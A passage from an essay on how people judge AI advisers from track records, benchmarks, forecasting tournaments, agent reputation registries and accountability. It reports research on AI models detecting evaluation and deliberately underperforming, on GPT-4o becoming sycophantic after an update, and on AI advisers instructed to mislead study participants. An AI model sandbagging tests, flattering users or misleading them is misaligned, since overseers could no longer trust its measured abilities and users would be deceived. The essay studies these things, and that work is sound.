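Even complete and public records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs with some error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's average score so far. In one version of the model the scientists only rank one another, while in the other they also move their beliefs towards those of the best scorers.

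The scientists who learned from one another ended up less accurate. Their community was also worse at recognising experts, an ability Huang calls meta-expertise, because the scientists consulted most were less likely to be the accurate ones. In the early rounds, some scientists scored well by luck, and the others adopted their mistaken beliefs. Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, their predictions were too similar for the scores to separate better scientists from worse ones.

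Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored one another's opinions for the first 50 tosses, but only modestly when half of them chose their sources at random. Huang doubts that many fields can wait like this, because experiments are often expensive and good data scarce. The result also depends on how people learn. In a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, which Huang contrasts with her own, scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see results only for those they have consulted, and the networks that form are reliable. Still, Huang's model gives laypeople a reason to be cautious about trusting whichever experts other experts admire, even when the admiration rests on real past successes.

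### Four experiments with AI advisers

Until recently, nearly all such experiments used human advisers or advice in a fixed format, such as a number. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an AI adviser's record in ordinary conversation. They ran four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans filed in advance. After exclusions, these had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants.

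Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and it argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

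In the first four conversations, the adviser was right 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Switched after a 100% record | After a 50% record | After a 0% record |
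|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which participants had little confidence in their own answer, which helps to explain the high figures. In the third, it was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model had to talk them out of something they knew. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see the correct answers or not. Those who saw them followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Among those who did not, 48% followed the model that had been wrong every time and 38% followed the one that had been right every time.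 This group showed no preference for the better model, but the 10-point difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that they preferred the worse one.

People without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to the AI's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But resisting false claims did not make people warier of the AI afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

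Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned without feedback, and the agreement formula helps to explain why Jones and colleagues' participants did not. Jones and colleagues arranged that the adviser agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, whatever its record. The participants' own confident answers to those questions were right half the time, which makes a equal to 0.5, the value at which agreement carries no information. People who know something about a subject may therefore notice a bad AI adviser sooner than these participants did, although an AI system can explain away a suspicious answer in conversation, which an adviser who only says "left" or "right" cannot do. The result applies best where the listener's own knowledge is a poor guide, as the heart patient's is in cardiology.

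### How feedback changed people's trust

Trust in the AI started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin cautiously and trust it more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, the always-wrong model persuaded 56% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, while the half-right model's rate fell from 77% to 54%. In the fourth experiment, the AI's success rate was already 83% in the first conversation. With a perfect record it reached 90% by the last, but that rise could have been due to chance. People therefore relied on the AI from the beginning, and its record mainly affected them by making them rely on it less when they saw mistakes. When they weren't shown the mistakes, they kept relying on it as before.

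Some results suggest that a good record can also raise trust. The first conversations in the fourth experiment contained more true claims than the last ones, which made the AI look more persuasive at the start. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, its success rose from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, showing people the correct answers cut the always-wrong model's success from 48% to 21%, but the always-right model's success was 38% without the answers and 67% with them. No preregistered test covered that second difference. A good record may add most when people are sure of their own answer and need a strong reason to give it up.

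A record of mistakes was also a weak deterrent when people were unsure. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed it on the final question, after seeing it make four mistakes in four conversations. They also could not tell why it was wrong. The model had been instructed to mislead them, but they rated this explanation and honest error about equally likely, at 5.9 and 5.7 out of 7. A track record shows how often an adviser is wrong, but people also need to know whether the adviser is working against them.

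Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating the AI's answer. When they received feedback, 25% followed the AI's answer after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors. The preregistered test found no sign that a record mattered more in conversation than when participants saw only the answer. Participants may have been learning how far to rely on a source, as a patient learns about a heart monitor, without coming to trust it as they would a person.

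### The comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers described both only as "an advisor". Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a record, the figures were 83% and 50%. The AI persuaded participants 90% of the time when its record was perfect and 55% when it was half right, a difference of 35 points. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a 6-point difference that could be due to chance.

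Of the participants who had a human adviser, 53% thought they had been talking to an AI, and these participants were about as easy to persuade as the rest. The AI's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from a general faith in machines. The human advisers were ordinary people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned them answers to defend, and in 48% of conversations they argued against their own original answer. Even when their side was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. For example, one said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants noticed that human advisers who were consistently right made few errors, but did not rate them as more reliable.

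A cardiologist who could explain her correct answers might gain as much from a good record as the AI did. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because none of its human advisers was an expert. It also always showed people the correct answers, so it can't show how humans and AI compare without feedback. The other three experiments used students at one American university, and in all four the participants had a single session and were not paid for being right. People who use the same AI system for months, with their own money or health at stake, might learn more, but they will seldom see the correct answer within minutes.

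### Where users find out that an answer was wrong

Users get quick feedback on some everyday AI answers, such as how to restart a router or write a spreadsheet formula. Jones and colleagues point out that other feedback arrives late, as with advice on investments, diet or careers. Feedback may also be hard to interpret, since a job application can fail for many reasons besides the covering letter. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a settled answer. People mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to catch its errors. Feedback is therefore scarce in many of the cases where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

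Users can also misremember or misread the feedback they get. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a simulated system that found objects in pictures. Those who corrected its mistakes by redrawing boxes judged it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. When the system instead picked out the words that showed what a text was about, which is partly a matter of opinion, people thought it was improving, although it was not. Users' impressions of a system's accuracy can therefore drift in either direction, which is a good reason to have someone else track it.

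### Forecasting as a test of AI track records

AI systems could have much better documented track records than human experts. Software can log every answer, and a tester can ask a system a thousand questions overnight, which would be impractical with a cardiologist. If the results are public, users don't have to rely on their own memory or on a pundit's account of her successes. Forecasting is a good test of this idea because its questions have definite answers and both people and AI systems attempt them.

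*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. Nobody knows the answers at the time of the forecast, so a system cannot have learned them from its training data. This avoids a common flaw in AI track records. *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters, because those claims relied on tests with already settled questions, where information about the outcomes can leak in. In 2024, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 ForecastBench questions.

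In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

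Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute was comparing improving AI systems with an outdated human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself listed this limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection also shows an unexpected strength of AI records, which are easier to keep current because retesting software costs much less than retesting people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* added that only a fraction of the questions had been resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

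High scores can also come from copying. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they received, and that none of the 527 tested by August had reliably beaten it. A system that just repeated the price would therefore have ranked near the top, but it would have added no independent evidence, like the disciples in Goldman's example of the guru.

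The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems (bots) compete each season. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest standings. The team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it trailed by 0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

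Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

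These tournaments also show that someone who chooses a bot without seeing its record could do much worse than someone who has seen it. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points a question, while a team of the ten best almost matched them. Users don't have to build a bot's record from their own experience. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on a system after reading that it was more accurate.

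In forecasting, AI systems can have records that are longer, more current and easier to inspect than those of most human experts. Tournaments can produce these records because each question has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Most questions people ask AI systems have neither. A company can log millions of medical answers, but the log does not record what happened to the patients afterwards. To score the answers, someone would have to follow up with the patients, which is as slow and expensive as doing so to score a doctor's advice.

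The leading forecasting systems also differ from the assistants most people use. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a chat assistant's answer to the heart patient will be. He would need to know how often that assistant had been right about cases like his, and somebody would first have to find out how those cases ended.

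## Why an AI's past performance is hard to generalise from

A heart patient may not know how an AI assistant has done on cases like his, but he has probably seen it answer other questions. It may have correctly explained his insurance policy and solved his daughter's calculus homework. If a person had done both, the patient would have some idea what else that person could do. People who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones of the same kind, so parents who have seen a tutor solve calculus problems don't check her work on fractions.

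A person's skills go together for good reasons. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, and most calculus exercises also give practice in arithmetic. Cardiologists go through similar training, so one who can read a difficult tracing has almost certainly learned to take a pulse. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the assumption behind such inferences the Ability Model. In this model, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, and some results reveal more about ability than others.

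Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 1%), but only about 2.7 times as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 30%). Someone who thinks much less of a student after a mistake on an easy problem is therefore reading the evidence correctly.

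Generalising from past performance can mislead people about AI systems, because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged". A system may do well on one task and fail another that looks similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed much the same.

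*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) suggests one way a system can learn something hard without fully learning the easier thing it depends on. It describes a network trained on an artificial task where a harder rule uses the result of a simpler one. The network learned only a patchy version of the simpler rule. The part that the harder rule needed became easier to read from the network's internal activity, and the rest became harder to read. Even after explicit training on the simpler rule, the network's version of it was mostly but not exactly right. These gaps accounted for some, but not all, of the network's failures on the harder rule, and large language models may have other sources of unevenness.

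### How people choose what to ask a model

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, fix the questions in advance. Users choose their own, and they choose partly by what they have already seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured a model's performance on the questions that people choose to give it:

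deployed performance = sum over all questions x of h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)).

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x|f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. These shares add up to 1, and they depend on f because people give different questions to different models. The result is the fraction of the model's answers that are right in actual use.

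A model that can answer everything its rival can may still score lower when people choose what to ask it. This can't happen when the share of each kind of question is fixed, as on a benchmark. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap nobody would expect in a person. Suppose a user has equal numbers of questions of all three kinds. If he realises that the first model can do only arithmetic, he uses it only for that, and 100% of the answers he gets are right. If he sees the second model do well and trusts it with all his mathematics, 67% are right.

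He is worse off with the stronger model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it easily could in medicine. With 30 questions of each kind, the weaker model gives him 30 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger gives him 60 right and 30 wrong. The two models are equally useful to him only if a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

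To find out how people extend their trust, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The researchers call the link between what people have seen and what they then expect the human generalisation function. It is written b(x|x′, f) and gives the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

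For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect anyone's view of the model's arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough that BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, could predict from the text of two questions whether an estimate would change. It scored 0.81 on the scale that Li and Steyvers used for confidence scores, where 0.5 means no information and 1 is perfect. A baseline given only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. The average probability of a change that BERT predicted was 46% after wrong answers and 32% after right ones.

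When people used a model's earlier answers to predict how it would do on other questions, their predictions did not always match its performance. Llama-2 (70B), for instance, correctly tracked which positions footballers were playing after they swapped places, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

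Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever he thinks it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 came first and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last. At a 99% threshold, the two swapped places. People who had seen GPT-4 do well expected too much of it elsewhere, and the higher threshold puts far more weight on wrong answers. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers simulated people's beliefs with BERT instead of watching anyone use the models. All eight models are also now old. The result is evidence that a stronger model can be harder to use well, but it is weaker evidence that this is true of today's strongest models.

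A smaller comparison, limited to chemistry questions and logic puzzles, supports the idea that people generalise better about one another than about language models. Participants saw an answer from either a person or a language model, without knowing which, and predicted whether the next one would be right. When they were confident that it would be, it was right more often if it came from a person. The human answers came from only 15 people, and the comparison provides little evidence about other subjects.

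### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux studied the mistaken assumption that problems people find difficult are also difficult for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

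Another 1,133 participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do, and were rewarded for accuracy. Those predicting ChatGPT expected its success to fall as problems got harder for humans, though about half as steeply as the other group expected for a person. After seeing one result, they lowered their expectations more if ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more if it had solved a hard problem than an easy one. In a talk on the podcast Colloquy, the speaker summarised the results by saying that people's expectations of other people were fairly accurate, but that they overestimated AI on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

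More experience did not fully correct the error. In a further experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. If both kinds were equally common, this would give 72% right answers, compared with 66% from using the AI for everything.

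When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to expect the AI's strengths to follow a human pattern.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a reasonable person might make and others were not. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be a more reasonable mistake than a comparison of baby food. After the less reasonable mistakes, trust fell 75% further, and 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot,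 compared with 49% after the more reasonable ones. The share who went on to use it was 1.3%, compared with 3.3%, but those figures represent only about 6 and 15 people.

The parents who lost trust in Dewey judged it on a few bad answers, though most of its answers were very helpful. Odd mistakes would be a sensible reason to avoid a human adviser, since a person who confuses car seats with baby food is probably not listening. They are a much weaker reason to avoid an AI system that can misread one wording of a question and answer another well.

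People also seem to expect an AI system's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the AI and the other person for accuracy on each topic. Participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and the other person to beat them by 0.8.

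Two-thirds of the participants saw the real scores after every set. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but still thought its abilities across topics were more closely linked than a person's. By the end, they also rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. The study used question-answering models from before 2023, but it found a bias in people's expectations, which may have changed less than the models have.

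### When easy mistakes did not matter more

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A higher bid meant more confidence in the tool.

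| Hypothesis | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| H1: more errors lower bids | Average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
| H2: errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard ones | 23 cents against 25 cents, a gap that could be due to chance | No |
| H3: the effect of easy errors grows when there are several | No sign of this | No |
| H4a: three easy errors are about as damaging as five hard ones, within 5 cents | Within the margin | Yes |
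| H4b: one easy error is about as damaging as three hard ones, within 5 cents | Narrowly missed the threshold for significance | No |

Participants cared how often the tool failed, but the experiment found no reliable evidence that they bid less when it failed on easy diagrams. This may be because of the design. Dreyfuss and Raux measured how people updated after a single result, so participants had to guess the other results from their assumptions about difficulty. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, ordered roughly by difficulty, and then a summary that included the error rate, so participants could see where the tool failed and had less need to guess.

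Anthis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and point out that people rely on calculators without expecting them to hold a conversation. On this view, an unfamiliar pattern of abilities is not a problem if users can learn it. But few AI systems come with ten ordered examples of the user's task. The experiment also doesn't rule out that errors on easy tasks have a modest effect, and on a separate questionnaire, people's expectations of AI in general fell more after such errors.

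Ordinary use of AI does not seem to teach people how it behaves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict the choices that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf in problems about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people themselves chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately. Those with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than the rest.

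### Whether newer models are less uneven

Newer models are much better overall, but their abilities are still uneven on the available tests. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) first gave models parts of a standard human intelligence test. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near the top of the human range on verbal comprehension and working memory. On reasoning about pictures, five of the six models scored below 99% of people.

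The researchers then wrote a harder test of 428 questions and gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The odds of a right answer were more than 50 times higher for the newest than for the oldest. On a question where the oldest had an even chance, the newest would be right about 98% of the time. But the models improved unevenly. They came close to mastering algebra puzzles described in words, improved more slowly when the same kind of puzzle came as a picture, and made little progress at noticing what was missing from an image. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, were similarly uneven on visual tasks. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may have closed some of the gaps.

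Gans offers a reason why an AI system can improve without its performance becoming more even. He compares the system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer, and the planks between them sag more on long spans. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, doubling the number of pylons could shorten them to 1 and 4 metres. Every span would be safer, but the long ones would still be four times as long as the short ones.

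With enough improvement, an AI system will correctly answer nearly everything its users ask, and they will no longer need to know where it is weak. Until then, improvement can make the problem worse for users who overestimate the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited time among projects and puts less effort into each as the AI improves. A better AI always leads to more successful work if the worker judges it correctly, but within a certain range it leads to less if the worker overrates it, because the worker withdraws too much effort. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. Qi and Wang did not test the model on real workers.

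### Whose record it is

A cardiologist's record belongs to one person, whose skills change slowly. A product name such as Gemini can cover a series of models, and a user who judged 3.1 Pro by his experience with 1.5 Flash would be badly wrong. Even one model can behave differently depending on its settings, such as how long it works on a question before answering. Its behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a company or app developer gives it before the user types anything. Two apps built on the same model may therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

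An AI system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and more readily endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that the update had done well in most of its tests before release, and that none of those tests had been designed to track sycophancy. A user who had spent months learning how far to trust GPT-4o was now using a model that behaved differently, and could have noticed the change only from its answers.

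This makes it hard for anyone to build up a personal record of a system's accuracy. The listener in the earlier example, checking one answer a week, would need almost a year to check fifty, and the system may well change several times in that period. When a clinic replaces its doctors, its reputation is still some evidence of quality if the same managers choose the replacements carefully. Similarly, a company that has released several reliable models gives users some reason to expect the next one to be reliable. But the company's record is little help in predicting which questions the new model will get wrong.

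### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Published test results avoid some of these difficulties. A tester can name the exact version and settings, and repeat the test after each update. Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores, make the results easy to find. But a high score can overstate how well a model will work for a user.

One reason is selection. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 100 questions. Chance alone will make some versions score higher than others, and the best is likely to score about 87%. If the company publishes only that score, readers will overestimate the model by about 7 points. A longer test reduces the problem, as does retesting the chosen version on new questions.

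Contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, can also inflate the model's score. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a test and can solve 70% of new ones, it will score 79%. Questions about future events, as on ForecastBench, avoid this problem, but many subjects have no such questions.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately performed below their ability. These experiments took place in controlled settings and do not show how often this affects published scores, but they do mean that a model that behaves well on a test may not behave well in ordinary use.

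Even a clean score is an average, and the user's question may be unlike most of those on the test. Gans uses a bridge to show how much an average can differ from what a user encounters. An engineer who averages the spans of 2 and 8 metres gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under his feet is 6.8 metres. If he can safely cross spans of only up to 6 metres, he should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is below his limit. When the gaps are random, as in Gans's full model, the average gap that users encounter is exactly twice the overall average.

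The calculation assumes that the benchmark counts each span once, however long it is. A test that drew its questions at random from those users ask would give the walker's figure, so better sampling can solve this part of the problem, but not the part that arises because one user's questions differ from another's. If the heart patient could see where the pylons were, he could use the AI where it was reliable and ask a doctor elsewhere. Gans finds that learning where they are by trial and error is slow when questions vary in many ways.

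### Reputation registries for AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, increasingly deal with other agents that their owners know nothing about. One proposed solution is a public record of customer feedback. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. Its registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. One gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback about it, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of its work.

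*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that the feedback registry had 505,567 entries by 1 September 2026. The track record is less rich than that total suggests, because the entries came from only 21,872 addresses, an average of about 23 each. On one blockchain, BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries. On another, Gnosis, a single address wrote every entry there.

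The number of addresses matters because repeated opinions from one source add little evidence, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose disciples repeat his views. Even 21,872 addresses probably overstates the number of independent reviewers, since one person can open many. Shen and colleagues note that a client who only checks whether an agent has feedback would not notice how few reviewers wrote it.

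*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched the registries on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026, for reviewers who seemed to be acting together under many identities.

| Blockchain | Share of reviewers that looked coordinated | Share of rated agents with no feedback once those reviews are gone | Median cost of posting feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
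| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another address for a few cents. Some scores measure how often an agent is online and others how often it succeeds, so averaging them makes little sense. Few reviewers offer evidence that they used the agent. *AgentValve* (2026), citing the same measurements, notes that more than 98% of feedback records include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. By the likelihood-ratio test, praise is nearly worthless as evidence of quality if a bad agent can buy it as cheaply as a good one can.

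An agent's record may also remain in use after the agent has been replaced. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell along with its feedback, and the buyer can run entirely different software under that identity. A restaurant's new owner can similarly keep its name and reviews, but diners can at least see that the menu has changed.

Some of these faults have plausible remedies. Shen and colleagues suggest making agents' owners put down a deposit, or requiring reviewers to prove that they are distinct people. *AgentValve* proposes a network in which honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others, so that a group of fake identities cannot raise that limit by vouching for one another. Such safeguards could make a client more confident that an agent's good reviews were genuine, but the client would still have to guess whether an agent that had translated contracts well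 could also check them for errors.

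## Accountability: what an adviser stands to lose

A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's past answers still has some reason to expect care if he could sue her for a careless one, or if a medical board could take away her licence. Accountability of this kind covers four things. An adviser is identifiable if people can find out who gave the advice and connect it with the rest of her work. She is answerable if she has to give her reasons when others ask for them. She faces a penalty if she can lose money or work over a bad answer. And she may care about her standing, so that she would hate her colleagues to discover a mistake even if they could do nothing about it.

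Most doctors are accountable in all four ways, but an adviser can be accountable in some ways and not others. An anonymous peer reviewer gives reasons to an author who never learns her name. A surgeon who refuses to explain himself can still lose his licence. A retired professor can no longer be dismissed, but he may check every figure because his former colleagues will read the result.

The patient cannot use all four equally well. He is often no better at judging a doctor's reasons than at judging her advice, and he cannot see how much she cares what her colleagues think. But he can see her name on the door, and he knows roughly what a court or a medical board could do to her. The penalty depends on the name because an adviser has to be found before anyone can punish her.

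### How a penalty makes confidence informative

Suppose Dr Brandt can state her advice confidently or hedge it. If she is confident, she gains an amount G, because more patients follow her. If she turns out to be wrong and someone traces the error to her, she loses L. Let p be her own estimate of the chance that she is right, and d the chance that an error comes to light. Confidence pays only if

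G > (1 − p) × d × L, which is the same as p > 1 − G ÷ (d × L).

If the loss is 20 times the gain and half of all errors come to light, Dr Brandt will sound confident only when she is more than 90% sure. A patient who knows no cardiology can infer that from her tone. If only one error in 20 comes to light, she gains by sounding confident whatever she believes, so he can't infer from her tone how sure she is.

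A heavier penalty can make a doctor's advice less informative. If the loss were 200 times the gain, she would hedge unless she was more than 99% sure, and the patient could not tell a hedge that meant 60% from one that meant 98%. The calculation also assumes that she knows how sure she ought to be. A doctor who thinks she is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, can in good faith give a firm answer when she should hedge.

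Some of a doctor's errors are more likely to be discovered than others. A botched heart procedure is usually obvious, while an unnecessary one often looks like a success. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the patient more reason to believe Dr Brandt when she says she can do the procedure safely than when she says he needs it.

Listeners also penalize advisers by withdrawing trust. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reported that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated a 2008 follow-up experiment by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney. In the repeat, 108 participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who disagreed about which driver was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident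 about it. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose account to believe. They did this again after learning that both witnesses had picked the wrong man, and once more after learning that the real passenger had an identical twin.

| What participants had learned | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of unconfident witness | Share believing the confident one |
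|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both picked the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |

The confident witness started out more credible than the other, lost far more credibility after the error, and regained most of it once participants saw that anyone could have made the same error. In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses picked the right man, but camera footage then showed that neither could have seen his face. The confident witness's credibility fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the other witness's 3.94. People seem to punish confidence that the evidence doesn't justify, even when the claim is true. This is sensible, because a lucky guess is no sign that the next answer will be right.

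In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues explain this by arguing that a confident speaker invites others to rely on her and risks her reputation if that reliance proves misplaced. In their experiments, people followed a confident adviser over a hesitant one, but trusted the hesitant one more after the advice proved bad. Trust also fell further when people had followed an adviser for her confidence rather than her competence. Participants in all these studies soon found out that the advice or testimony was wrong or rested on weak evidence, so the results show that listeners are willing to punish misplaced confidence, but not that they often find out about it.

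### Licences and false claims to them

A professional licence exposes an adviser to a larger penalty than individual listeners can impose. The entry test keeps out many people who cannot do the work, but after that, the licence is valuable to a patient mainly because the licensing board can take it away. Dr Brandt would lose one patient's fees if that patient left, while losing her licence would end her income from all of them, so she has something at stake even with a patient she will never see again. The board can also demand records that no patient could obtain, which makes bad practice more likely to be discovered. If the board rarely investigates anyone, however, her licence is little more than proof that she once passed an exam.

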